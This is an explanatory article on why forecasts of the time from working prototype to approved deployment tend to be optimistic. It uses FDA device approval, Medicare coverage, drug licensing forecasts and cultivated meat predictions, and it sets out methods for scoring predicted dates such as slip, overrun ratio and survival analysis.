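# How technologists misjudge the time from working prototype to approved deployment

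## The steps from a working prototype to approved use

Technology forecasts estimate when a new product or ability will arrive, and many concern a product that already works in some form. Its makers, or people who follow the field, predict the year in which ordinary customers will have it. Medicines, medical devices, aircraft, reactors and driverless cars need a regulator's permission first, and the predicted year often passes with nothing on sale. A working prototype is a device, product or program that has done its main task once under real or near-real conditions. Approved deployment is use by ordinary customers with every permission the law requires.

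Investors care about the length of this wait because a company without sales lives on money raised in advance, and waiting six years instead of four can use it all up. Regulators care because they get blamed for late products. Legislators who are too quick to blame regulators may loosen a rule that caused no delay and overlook a slow step elsewhere. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) face the same gap, since a program may pass a medical exam long before any hospital lets it treat patients. A forecaster who treats the date of the test as the date of use will misjudge how soon AI changes the work.

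Medical devices are a good example of these steps because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a device may go on sale, publishes its procedure and timings. In an invented example, a company of forty people builds a coin-sized implant that stimulates a nerve in the chest to stop asthma attacks. Nothing like it is on the market.

### From prototype to permission

A surgeon places the implant in a sheep, and it opens the animal's airway during a spasm. The company now has a working prototype, and its next steps depend on the device's risk. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sorts devices into three classes, and implants generally fall into the highest, class III. A class III device needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Many moderate-risk devices take an easier route, the 510(k),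 in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

The US National Institutes of Health's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Therapeutic Devices* (2024), written for inventors, warns that the approval strategy may affect early prototypes and the tests they need. For example, the implant in the sheep might have a battery that can't be sterilised, and the engineers would then have to rebuild a working device.

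The company next tests the implant in the laboratory and in animals, then runs a trial in people. The trial needs a special permission called an investigational device exemption (IDE). Under the FDA's *IDE Responsibilities*, the company cannot begin until both the FDA and an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people in the trial, have agreed. Either body can delay the implant at this stage, and so can the patients' results. If the company judges that an unexpected side effect poses an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected part of the trial within five working days, and it needs both bodies' consent to resume. Even a trial that finishes without interruption may show that the implant does too little.

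The company decides when to apply. FDA staff then have 45 days to tell it whether the application is complete enough to review, according to the FDA's *PMA Review Process*. They can refuse an application that lacks required parts, or whose data are unclear or could not withstand scientific scrutiny. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) reports that the agency received 69 applications for high-risk devices in fiscal year 2024 and turned back six at this first check.

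During the main review, specialists in medicine, statistics and engineering read the file, inspectors may visit the factory, and auditors check the trial records. A first-of-its-kind device generally also goes before a panel of outside experts, who meet in public and make a recommendation that the FDA may reject. When reviewers find a serious gap, they send the company a major deficiency letter. According to AdvaMed (2023), the device makers' trade association, this letter stops the FDA's review clock until the company answers in full.

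The review can end in four ways. The FDA may approve the implant, or send an "approvable" letter, which means it will approve the implant if the company meets stated conditions, such as passing a factory inspection. It may send a "not approvable" letter, after which the company can amend the application, contest the decision or withdraw. It may also deny approval outright. Of the 63 decisions on fiscal 2024 applications that did not go to a panel, eight were "not approvable". The FDA considers an application withdrawn if the company does not respond to a "not approvable" letter within 180 days.

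### From permission to ordinary use

Once the implant is approved, the company may sell it, but few patients can pay for the operation themselves. Insurers decide separately whether the implant counts as a covered benefit, which billing code identifies it and how much they will pay. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, matters most because its decisions often come before those of private insurers. Reviewing and publishing a new billing code alone takes 12 to 15 months.

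In *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration to Medicare*, Sexton, Perl and colleagues (2023) followed 281 devices and diagnostic tests that the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2019. Most did not need new Medicare coverage, because 107 could use existing codes and coverage and Medicare did not directly reimburse another 110, such as surgical supplies. The remaining 64 were novel and needed new coverage. By the end of 2022 only 28 of them had even nominal coverage, and the estimated median wait was 5.7 years from authorisation. Makers with fewer than 200 employees had a 19% chance of coverage within five years, against 68% for larger ones. Products with the best grade of clinical evidence had a 49% chance, against 28% for those without it. That difference was not statistically significant, but there may be a real effect that 64 products are too few to confirm.

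In April 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gave a much shorter wait of about a year or more for national coverage (CMS, 2026). That figure describes only the national route, and Medicare opened just three or four national decisions a year between 2018 and 2021. Sexton and colleagues counted every novel product, including those that never reached that stage. In August, CMS proposed a faster path that would cut the wait to about 60 days for moderate-risk devices and 90 for high-risk ones. It would admit only devices that the FDA has already designated as breakthroughs, and only before their main trial begins.

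The first sale can come before all this if a hospital bears the cost or an insurer pays claim by claim. Ordinary use takes longer, because hospitals have to decide to buy the implant, surgeons have to learn the operation, and doctors and patients have to prefer it to an inhaler. If demand outgrows the first factory, a second one may need its own FDA application and inspection. Even after the implant is in ordinary use, the FDA may withdraw its approval if the company fails to meet the conditions.

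### Four events that forecasts confuse

If the chief executive says in 2027 that the implant will be "in patients by 2030", the claim could refer to events years apart.

A demonstration is a single success, like the one in the sheep. It shows that the prototype can work but gives almost no information about how often it fails.

A permitted pilot puts the product into real use under a special exemption, but it does not count as approved deployment. The asthma trial is one such pilot. It can look like deployment from outside because it involves real surgeons and patients, but the company is not allowed to promote or test-market the implant, charge more than it needs to recover its costs, or claim that the implant is safe or effective.

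Full permission is the FDA's approval order. The implant may have no ordinary users on the day the FDA issues the order. Approved deployment starts when the first ordinary patient receives the implant under that order.

Wide use has no natural date, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as use by a tenth of the patients who could benefit. Suppose a chief executive forecasts that a medical product will reach patients by 2030, without saying whether that means in a trial or on sale. If the trial opens in 2029 and approval comes in 2032, the executive and an investor who expected sales can reasonably disagree about whether the forecast was correct or wrong by years.

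### Three kinds of delay

Once the event is defined, it can still happen late for several reasons. Readiness delay is time lost because the product does not yet work well enough to submit or sell. Review delay is the time between a complete application and the regulator's decision. Post-approval lag is the time between approval and ordinary use, which is spent on payment, insurance, contracts, training and production.

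Suppose the company plans to reach ordinary use 60 months after the sheep. Here are three ways in which it could arrive a year late, in months:

| What happens | Prototype to complete application | Review | Permission to ordinary use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 36 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Batteries fail in the trial and need a new design | 48 | 12 | 12 | 72 |
| The panel meets late and inspectors return to the factory | 36 | 24 | 12 | 72 |
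| Insurers want another year of data before they pay | 36 | 12 | 24 | 72 |

A patient waiting for the implant, or a journalist checking the old promise, sees the same 72 months in each case. The extra year passed at the FDA only in the case with the late panel.

### Why a late date does not convict the regulator

Working out who is to blame for a delay requires at least the date of the complete application and the date of the decision. For devices, the FDA also splits the time between those dates into its own days and the company's. Applications for high-risk devices from fiscal 2024 that did not go to a panel took an average of 320 days to reach a decision, of which 171 were the agency's and 149 the company's. The agency's share hardly varied. It met its 180-day target in 62 of 63 decisions and usually used nearly all of that time. The company's share ranged from 13 days or fewer in the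 quickest fifth of cases to 340 or more in the slowest fifth. Forecasters who were surprised by a slow decision in this group had mostly underestimated how long the company would take to answer.

The split shows who held the file, not who was at fault. If a deficiency letter asks for a durability test that the company should have run, the application was never complete and the wait is readiness delay. If it asks for an analysis that changes nobody's mind, the regulator caused the delay, but those months are still counted as the company's. The count also ends at the first decision, even an unfavourable one. The investment bank BTIG calculated that original high-risk approvals in the first half of 2026 took about 599 days on average, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. Those are different applications from the fiscal 2024 group, but part of the gap probably comes from companies that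 had to try again after a first refusal.

Rules can cause delay even when the review is quick. Institutional friction, meaning all delay that comes from rules and organisations rather than from the technology itself, can occur at any stage. The months spent waiting for a review board's consent come before the application, and those spent waiting for a billing code come after approval. The trial is the hardest part to classify. The FDA requires it, but surgeons and insurers would want evidence too, and a careful company would run some trial even if the law did not require one. The delay added by the regulator is therefore the difference in length between the required trial and the one that would have happened anyway, rather than the required trial's whole length. That difference cannot be calculated from published dates.

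### The planning fallacy and the reference class

A date can also be wrong from the day it is announced. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar projects did. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), who tested the idea on students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, stress that people hold this belief even while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Someone under the planning fallacy sincerely believes the early date, whereas a chief executive who is raising money has a reason to announce one without believing it. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, note that the error is frequent even when people are penalized for underestimating.

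Their explanation is that planners consider what could go wrong with each part of their project separately. Each mishap looks unlikely, so the plan looks safe, but the chance of at least one can be large. The asthma implant has seven steps ahead of it after the prototype: evidence, application, review, permission, payment, first sale and ordinary use. If each has a 90% chance of finishing on time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all seven do is 0.9^7, or about 48%. A planner who is 90% sure of each step should therefore expect to be late slightly more often than not. Early finishes seldom make up for delays elsewhere, because a factory inspection that ends a month early does not help while the trial data are still missing.

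The alternative is to set the plan aside and ask how long such projects usually take. This requires a reference class, a set of comparable past projects whose results provide the starting estimate. For the implant, the class might be all first-of-a-kind implants from small companies. A narrow class like this resembles the case closely but may contain only a handful of projects. There are plenty of projects in a broad class, such as all high-risk devices, but many will be new versions of familiar products with an easier path.

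Kahneman and Tversky say it is hard to find a reference class for predicting when a novel product will reach the market, because past examples look too different to compare. They suggest comparing percentage overruns instead. Development costs in unrelated technologies may not be comparable, but the percentages by which those costs exceeded their budgets can be, since they reflect how realistic the planning was. The same method can work for waiting times. An implant that took 72 months against a plan of 60 and a reactor that took twelve years against a plan of ten are very different projects, but both took 20% longer than planned.

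## How to score a predicted date

A forecaster can compare the overruns of implants and reactors only if the predictions about both were scored the same way. The arithmetic is a subtraction and a division, and most mistakes happen before it, when the scorer decides what a prediction meant and which predictions to count.

### What to write down

Each prediction gets its own row in a table, with the exact words, the speaker, the day it was made and the event it predicts. The exact words matter because "we hope to apply in 2027" easily becomes "on sale in 2027" in a headline. The speaker matters because a chief executive and an outside engineer may err in different directions. If a speaker repeats one date in twenty interviews, that counts as one prediction.

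The result can change completely depending on which day's prediction is scored. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a review of research on how people estimate time, describes a report on the costs of 31 large road projects in Norway. Compared with the budgets set as each project started, the average overrun was zero. Compared with the earlier estimates that parliament saw when it decided whether to build, the same roads cost 53% more on average. Likewise, if a company moves its predicted launch from 2027 to 2030 and then launches in 2030, it is on time by the new date and three years late by the old one. The scorer should keep the old prediction and enter the new one as a separate row.

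The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had its staff record forecasts in a similar table, shown in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022). Each row had a probability, an event and a deadline, preferably a calendar date rather than "in 1 year". Staff later marked each forecast true, false or not assessed.

Public predictions rarely come with a probability. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) points out that being right half the time is a good record for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a poor one for someone who claimed 90%. A speaker who says "2030" may mean the most likely year, or the earliest possible year if nothing goes wrong. Measuring how late the event came treats every date as a central estimate, so it makes speakers who meant the earliest year look worse than they are. *Analyzing and interpreting software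 development cost estimation error* includes this kind of mismatch among the causes of observed error unrelated to skill.

### Fixing the test before looking at the outcome

Before looking up what happened, the scorer has to write a test of fulfilment, a sentence that states what will count as the event, in which country, and which record the scorer will check. For the invented asthma implant, it could be "The FDA has approved the implant, and a US hospital has put it in a patient outside any trial." A scorer who already knew the outcome could pick whichever meaning of "in patients by 2030" suited their opinion of the company.

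Some forecasts are too vague to test. Muehlhauser contrasts a checkable 1977 forecast, that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, with a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The second could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions.

Even experts disagree about whether vague forecasts came true. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) discusses 100 predictions that futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Richard Albright had asked eight experts to rate the predictions independently, and the experts differed greatly on how many had come true. They agreed most on plain statements, such as the forecast that satellites would broadcast directly to home receivers, and least on ambiguous ones, such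 as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". By their average ratings, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate.

Scoring a predicted date requires a public record of the actual date. Regulators publish their approvals, but there is often no public record of the first ordinary sale. A scorer may have to use the approval date instead, which understates the slip by the time between approval and first sale.

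Scorers can file their plan in a public registry before they start, so that others can check that the test came first. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to study old long-range forecasts did this, so readers can see that they later used a slightly different set of documents than planned.

### How wording changes the score

Suppose a founder says in January 2020 that a product is "at least three years away", and it goes on sale in January 2029. Taken literally, the forecast was right, as it would have been for any launch after January 2023. Most listeners would have heard "about three years", and on that reading the forecast was six years too early. Dullaghan (2021) used the literal reading in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, a collection of forecasts about cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Three of the nine forecasts that Dullaghan marked as plausibly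 correct were of this "at least" kind.

Both readings of "at least" are valid. The literal one tests whether the speaker said anything false, and the ordinary one tests whether a listener who planned around the statement would have been misled. A reference class needs the ordinary reading, because a forecaster can't learn anything about delay from a lower bound that can never be too early. If the scorer doesn't want to guess what the speaker meant, it is safest to list "at least" statements separately and leave them out of the median.

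The word "driverless" causes a different problem, because it describes the product and not the date. A company might promise a driverless taxi service for 2025 and open one that year with nobody at the wheel, but with remote staff who sometimes help a car that gets stuck. If "driverless" means that nobody sits in the driver's seat, the slip is zero. If it means that no person ever helps, the forecast is still unresolved. People in the industry dispute which meaning is right, so a scorer can give both results.

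### Slip and overrun ratio

Once the row has a predicted date and an actual one, the calculation is short:

- slip = actual date − predicted date, in months
- overrun ratio = actual waiting time ÷ predicted waiting time, both counted from the day of the prediction

If a company says in January 2020 that its product will be approved in January 2024, and approval comes in January 2026, the slip is 24 months and the ratio of actual to predicted months is 72 ÷ 48 = 1.5. An early approval gives a negative slip and a ratio below 1. If the speaker gave a range, such as "three to four years", the scorer can use the midpoint, as long as every range is scored the same way.

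Both the slip and the ratio are worth reporting because each misleads in some cases. A launch promised for next month that takes a year has a slip of only 11 months but a ratio of 12. A reactor promised in ten years that takes fifteen has a ratio of only 1.5 but a slip of five years. Ratios are better for comparing technologies, while an investor deciding how much money to set aside needs the slip in months.

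Neither number measures skill by itself. A company forecasting the approval of its fifth pacemaker has an easier job than one forecasting the first implant of its kind. Muehlhauser therefore warns against comparing the accuracy of people who forecast different things.

### Ten forecasts, four still waiting

In an invented example, ten companies each say their product will be approved "in three years". Ten years later, regulators have approved six of the products, after 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 years. The other four companies are still waiting.

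For the six approved products alone, the median (middle) wait is 5.5 years, halfway between 5 and 6, which is about 1.8 times the predicted 3 years. For all ten products, the median falls between the fifth and sixth, which took 7 and 8 years, so it is 7.5 years, or 2.5 times the prediction. Leaving out the four unapproved products therefore cuts the typical slip from 54 months to 30.

The median works here because the scorer needs to know only that the last four products will take longer than eight years, not when they will arrive. An average requires a number for each of them, which nobody has. Prinja, Gupta and Verma (2010), in *Censoring in Clinical Trials*, note that unfinished cases make the usual averages unusable for waiting times. Entering ten years for each would give an average of 7.4, but that is only a minimum. If six of the ten companies were still waiting, the scorer could say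 only that the median was more than ten years.

Real forecasts are harder to score because people make them in different years. Suppose two of the four waiting companies made their forecasts only four and a half years ago. They haven't been waiting for ten years, so they can't simply go at the end of the list. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which works for any wait for an event, including an approval. Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored, meaning that only the minimum length of the wait is known.

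The usual technique is the Kaplan-Meier method, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I*. At each approval, the scorer works out what share of the products then under observation kept waiting, and multiplies these shares together:

| Years since forecast | Waiting just before | Approved | Share that kept waiting | Share still waiting overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
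| 4 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 67% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 53% |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 40% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 27% |

The number waiting drops from eight to six between years 4 and 5 because the two recent forecasts leave the count there. They still count as having passed year 4 without approval. The overall share still waiting falls below half at year 7, so the median wait is 7 years and the ratio is 2.3. Dropping the two recent forecasts would have given a median of 6.5 years, and treating them as approvals at 4.5 years would have given 5.5.

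When all four have waited ten years, the method gives almost the same answer as the simple list. The share still waiting is exactly 50% from year 7 to year 8, and the midpoint is again 7.5. Some scorers instead use the point where the curve first reaches 50%, as *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) does, and would report 7.

The method assumes that cases which leave the count early have the same prospects as those that stay. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who quit a trial because the drug made them ill, which breaks this assumption. Bankruptcies break it too, because if the scorer removes a product on the day its maker closes, the calculation treats it as though it would be as likely to be approved as the others, and the median comes out too short. It is better to count abandoned products as still waiting until the day of scoring.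 D'Arrigo and colleagues add that early and late entrants must also have the same chances, so forecasts from before and after a major change in the law need separate curves.

### Which predictions reach the sample

Studying only approved products makes delays look shorter, as the ten forecasts show. It also makes a chart of slip by year of forecast show forecasters steadily improving, even if nothing has changed. Suppose that in December 2026 someone scores all the approved products whose makers said in January 2023 that they would need three years. None can have slipped by more than 11 months, because any product with a longer delay hasn't been approved yet.

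Delays also look longer because pessimists are seldom quoted. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) gives several reasons for this in forecasts of human-level AI. People who expect it soon worry more and so write more about it, and publishers prefer alarming books. People who collect predictions also tend to record "it will arrive by 2029" and ignore "it will not". One early collection counted the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not Mitch Kapor, who bet against him. In a comment on Dullaghan's collection, the researcher Anders Sandberg suggested that some pessimists think a technology impossible and never answer, while others find the timing too uncertain to name a year.

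AI Impacts estimated that the median predicted date was less than a decade earlier in public statements than in surveys. It also argued in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who join a field tend to be hopeful about it, and estimated that bias to be on the order of decades. Both estimates compare groups of forecasters with one another, not with events, so they suggest whose views get recorded but don't show whose were right.

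Investors who back the company with the earliest launch date will usually pick one that underestimated the time it needs. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a similar problem with ten house painters whose time estimates are too high as often as too low. A customer who hires the cheapest will usually get one who underestimated the job, and will conclude that painters are always late. For some software contracts with five to ten bidders, the two researchers found that adding about 15% to the time estimate might make up for this.

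People also remember badly missed predictions, such as Napoleon's that he would defeat Russia in 20 to 30 days, and tend to forget projects that finished on time, such as a bridge that opened on the promised day. A sample of well-known cases will therefore exaggerate the usual delay. Muehlhauser notes that writers on both sides of the argument over long-range forecasting mostly choose anecdotes that suit them.

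These errors push in opposite directions, but nobody knows their sizes, so a scorer can't assume they cancel out. The best protection is to choose predictions by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as taking every dated launch statement in one trade journal in 2015. This removes the effect of memory and keeps unapproved products in the sample. It still misses pessimists who said nothing. A survey is better at including them, because respondents usually answer every question.

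### Why long waits always seem to have the worst forecasts

Plotting each slip against the actual waiting time is a poor way to test whether long projects have worse forecasts than short ones. The actual waiting time includes the slip, so a fitted line will nearly always slope upwards, even if long forecasts are no worse.

The ten forecasts are an extreme case. All of them were for three years, so the six approved products have slips of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years, which are their waiting times minus three. Plotted against waiting time, the slips form a perfect line with a slope of one. Because every forecast had the same length, the plot can't show anything about long forecasts.

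The same thing happens when the forecasts differ. Suppose that A = P + e, where P is the predicted wait, A is the actual wait, and e is luck unrelated to P. Forecasts of every length are then equally good, and a plot of slip against P is flat. But a plot of slip against A has a slope of var(e) ÷ (var(P) + var(e)), where var means variance, a measure of spread. This slope is always above zero, because bad luck increases both the wait and the slip. If luck varies as much as the predicted waits do, the slope is one half, and each extra year of waiting seems to bring six more months of slip.

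Bland and Altman (1995) found the same problem in medicine, in *Comparing methods of measurement*. They compared 200 blood pressure readings from a finger device with readings from the usual arm method. In the same data, the difference between the two rose with the finger reading (a correlation of +0.44) and fell with the arm reading (−0.14). When two sets of numbers are equally spread and have a correlation of r, their difference has a false correlation of size √((1 − r)/2) with either set. This is 0.5 for forecasts and outcomes with a correlation of 0.5.

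This trap has distorted research on project overruns. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies of whether bigger projects overrun more. All seven that measured size by actual time or cost found that they did, while those that measured it by the estimate found little or no such effect. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, concluded that such observational studies are not reliable evidence of a bias linked to size. Experiments avoid the trap because the researcher sets the size. In one, people guessed how long they would take to count stacks of paper, and they were more optimistic about the larger stacks. The effect may therefore be real, but an experiment on counting paper is weak evidence about projects like building a reactor.

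Using the predicted wait instead can create the opposite error. If some forecasters say ten years by mistake for a job that takes five, long forecasts will look too pessimistic. Bland and Altman recommend plotting against the average of the predicted and actual waits, but this works only if both have a similar spread, and luck usually spreads actual waits more widely. To find out whether large projects have worse forecasts, a researcher needs a measure of size that doesn't depend on either date, such as a reactor's planned output. Someone who only wants to correct a new date can still group past forecasts by predicted wait, since the actual wait isn't known when the date is announced. The result shows how much to add to a ten-year forecast, but not why the forecast was wrong.

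## Medicines and cultivated meat: two counted sets of company predictions

Drug companies and makers of cultivated meat have both predicted many dates, and researchers have checked each set of predictions against what happened. The drug companies gave theirs in confidence when a health agency asked, while the meat companies made theirs in public, mostly before any regulator had approved cultivated meat.

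### What drug companies told a British agency

In the years covered here, a horizon-scanning centre in Birmingham gave England's National Health Service (NHS) early warning of new drugs so that it could train staff and plan its spending. The centre's staff asked companies when they expected to apply for a European licence (the filing date) and when they expected to receive it, and kept the answers in a confidential database. The centre aimed to report on a new drug about 20 months before launch. Its reports helped determine which drugs were assessed by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to pay for.

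*Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compares those answers with the dates that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published. The EMA licensed 194 new drugs or new uses of existing drugs between 2009 and 2013, and the centre held a company forecast for 123 of them. The companies predicted the right month, or were one month early or late, for 44% of filings but only 24% of licences.

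Of the 108 licence forecasts in the database, 59 named a date that was too early, 26 were accurate and 23 named a date that was too late. For new drugs, the forecasts that were too early missed by 10.4 months on average, and those that were too late missed by 4.8 months. For new uses of existing drugs, the averages were 7.3 and 3.0 months. The most optimistic forecast was 75 months too early, and no licence came more than 15 months before its forecast date.

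The figures from Doos and colleagues allow a rough average for all 108 forecasts, which they do not report. If the forecasts that were too early missed by about ten months, those that were too late by about four and a half, and the accurate ones by nothing, the average slip is four to five months. The median slip is smaller. When the forecasts are ranked from most pessimistic to most optimistic, the middle two are the fifth and sixth smallest of the 59 optimistic errors, so the median is at least two months and probably not much more. Most of these companies were therefore close, and a few missed by years. These slips are measured only up to the licence and leave out the post-approval lag.

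### Late filings and long reviews

Doos and colleagues suggest that companies predicted filing dates better because they partly control when they file. The database held both dates for 80 drugs, which shows where the time went for those drugs.

Companies predicted the licence too early for 43 of the 80 drugs. For 23 of those, they had also predicted the filing too early, so the drug was already late when the review began. These drugs had a readiness delay, and perhaps some review delay too. For the other 20, nearly half of the 43, the filing forecast was accurate but the company had allowed too little time for the review.

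The law limits how long the EMA may take, and Doos and colleagues attribute the variation to whether the agency asks the company for more information. Some of the extra months probably passed while companies prepared their answers, as with the American device reviews. The published dates don't separate the agency's time from the companies', so they don't show that the EMA was slow. A company that names both dates has two chances to be wrong, and only nine of the 80 pairs were accurate throughout.

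### A fraction turned upside down

Doos and colleagues write in their abstract that almost two-thirds of the forecasts made in the last two years before the licence were accurate. If that were true, a health service could largely trust a date that lay 18 months away. The body of the paper has a different fraction: of the 26 accurate forecasts, 17 came from those last two years. That is the share of accurate forecasts that were recent, and a planner needs the share of recent forecasts that were accurate. The counts in the paper give it:

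| Months from forecast to licence | Too early | Accurate | Too late | Total | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 43% |
| 7–12 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| 13–18 | 13 | 7 | 8 | 28 | 25% |
| 19–24 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 25% |
| More than 24 | 30 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 20% |

Companies were accurate in 17 of the 63 forecasts (27%) they made in the two years before the licence, and in 9 of the 45 (20%) they made earlier. With groups this small, chance could easily produce a gap of seven percentage points. Only the forecasts from the last six months look clearly better, but that group contains just seven forecasts.

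The direction of the errors seems to change more. Of the forecasts made within two years of the licence, 46% predicted too early a date, against 67% of those made more than two years before. But the table sorts forecasts by how long the licence actually took. A drug that its maker expected in 20 months but took 30 is in the bottom row because it was late, so that row is bound to have more optimistic forecasts.

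The line that Doos and colleagues fitted to the 59 optimistic forecasts falls into the same trap, because it sets the error against the actual wait. On that line, each extra month between forecast and licence goes with another 0.54 months of error. It also depends heavily on three drugs whose makers gave their forecasts more than five years before the licence. Without them the slope falls to 0.13 and the correlation from 0.70 to 0.26. (The second line has a misprint as well. It gives a negative error at 25 months, the median wait for this group, although every forecast in the group was at least two months too early. Changing a minus sign to a plus would fix it.)

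### Drugs that never got a licence

Doos and colleagues counted only drugs that won a licence, so forecasts for drugs that failed their last trial or were still waiting at the end of 2013 are missing. When a company had revised its date, they used the last one it gave before the centre issued its report, so any earlier, more hopeful dates are also missing.

All of this makes the companies' predictions look more accurate than they were, though nobody can tell by how much without the missing forecasts. Of the 108 licences, 49 (45%) arrived by the predicted date or within a month after it. If, for every two licensed drugs, there was another that had a forecast but never got a licence, the total would be 162 forecasts and the on-time share would fall to 30%.

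### 273 predictions about cultivated meat

Cultivated meat had a working prototype by August 2013, when Mark Post of Maastricht University presented a beef burger grown from cells. The 142-gram burger cost €250,000, according to Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*. People had been predicting a launch since at least 2006. Neil Dullaghan gathered 273 public forecasts for *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*. Journalists at *Mother Jones* had collected 186 of them, mostly from companies and a handful of researchers. Another 11 came from the charity Animal Charity Evaluators, and Dullaghan found the other 76.

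The first sale took place on 19 December 2020 at a restaurant in Singapore, where the American company Eat Just sold chicken nuggets made of about 70% cultivated meat. Two nugget dishes cost 23 Singapore dollars, about 17 US dollars, and the company lost money on them. This barely qualified as permitted sale to paying customers, since the restaurant belonged to a private members' club, which had stopped offering the nuggets by October 2021 because of production delays.

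In the first count, in 2021, 65 forecasts about the sale of cultivated meat had come due, and 56 were wrong. By January 2022, 90 had come due and 80 were wrong. All 80 overestimated how much cultivated meat would be on sale.

Dullaghan warns that the forecasts are probably not a representative sample and did not come from a systematic search. Few speakers gave a probability, and many forecasts are so vague that another scorer might judge them differently, although Dullaghan doubts this would change the overall result.

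The scoring also counted only forecasts with dates up to January 2022. A 2015 forecast that cultivated meat would go on sale in 2030 would have been ten years too pessimistic, but it would not have been counted, so it is unsurprising that all the errors lean the same way. Many of the 80 errors also depend on a single event, so they are not independent evidence. If Eat Just had begun selling in Singapore two years earlier, many of the wrong forecasts would have been right. The drug forecasts are more independent, since each drug had its own trials and review.

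The forecasts that came true are not very impressive. Of the nine in the first count, three were "at least" statements, one came from Eat Just in the week of the sale, and the other five gave two to seven years. Nobody in the collection correctly predicted a sale more than seven years ahead.

Counting forecasts as right or wrong hides how far they missed. Dullaghan drew nine of the failed ones at random as examples, and six of them score as follows:

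| Who and when | Predicted sale | Actual sale | Slip (months) | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Kosnik, scientist, June 2006 | within 5 years | December 2020 | 114 | 2.9 |
| Jason Matheny, New Harvest, August 2009 | within 10 years | December 2020 | 16 | 1.1 |
| SuperMeat, January 2018 | in supermarkets within 3 years | not yet | over 70 | over 2.9 |
| Eat Just, February 2018 | by the end of 2018 | December 2020 | 24 | 3.4 |
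| Memphis Meats, March 2018 | in restaurants by 2019 | 2023 | over 36 | about 3 |
| Eat Just, February 2019 | during 2019 | December 2020 | 12 | 2.2 |

Matheny, of the non-profit New Harvest, made a forecast ten years ahead and was wrong by 16 months, which is good by most standards. Eat Just predicted a launch ten months ahead and missed by 12 months. Both count equally as failures. Kosnik's forecast depended on funding and vigorous research, so a strict scorer might leave it out. Because all six forecasts are failures, their ratios can't be used as the typical overrun for the whole collection.

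### What was on sale by late 2026

Nobody appears to have scored the whole collection again since January 2022. When Dullaghan first published it, 113 forecasts about market sale were still unresolved. Most of them concerned particular companies or meats other than chicken, and most were due by 2026. The record of approvals and sales gives a fair idea of how accurate they have been.

Seven companies have clearance to sell at least one cultivated meat product, according to *Where cultivated meat can be sold* by the Good Food Institute (GFI), a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. GFI names Singapore, the United States and Australia as places where sale is possible. The products it lists include Vow's quail in Singapore and Australia and, in the United States, Wildtype's salmon, Mission Barns' pork fat and Believer Meats' chicken. Singapore has since approved cultivated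 beef. Companies have applications under review in at least eleven countries or regions.

Sales of cultivated meat are tiny. Mission Barns made the first US grocery sale in November 2025, when it sold a limited number of meatballs made of pea protein and cultivated pork fat at one shop in Berkeley, California. Wildtype sells salmon to restaurants at a premium, and its chief executive, Justin Kolbeck, described its output in AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* as "microbrewery-scale" and still mostly made by hand. Mark Post predicted in 2017 that most companies would have small, fairly expensive products on the market by 2020 or 2021, and that prices would suit the broader public by 2023 to 2025. Both predictions were wrong. Aleph Farms forecast in December 2018 that its steak would be ready to sell within two years, but in 2026 it was still preparing the launch while it waited for clearance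 in Switzerland and Singapore.

Approval has not guaranteed that a company survives either. Believer Meats closed in December 2025 although it had US clearance for its chicken. The Dutch company Meatable closed the same month, and SCiFi Foods had closed in June. Investment in the sector fell from $989 million in 2021 to $82.6 million in 2025, according to AgFunder, the investment firm that owns AgFunderNews.

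Italy and Hungary have banned cultivated meat nationwide, according to Food Safety Magazine. At least nine US states have banned it or restricted state funding for it. The Texas ban took effect in September 2025 and lasts at least two years, according to *Texas becomes the 7th US State to ban Cultivated Meat* (2025). A federal appeals court has upheld Florida's ban, ruling that federal meat inspection law does not override it, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026). The European Union has approved no cultivated meat for sale. Britain will keep making its own safety decisions under a November 2026 deal with the EU, according to Astley (2026), in *EU-UK reset agreement grants exemption for cultivated meat and precision fermentation*.

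### Why the meat came late

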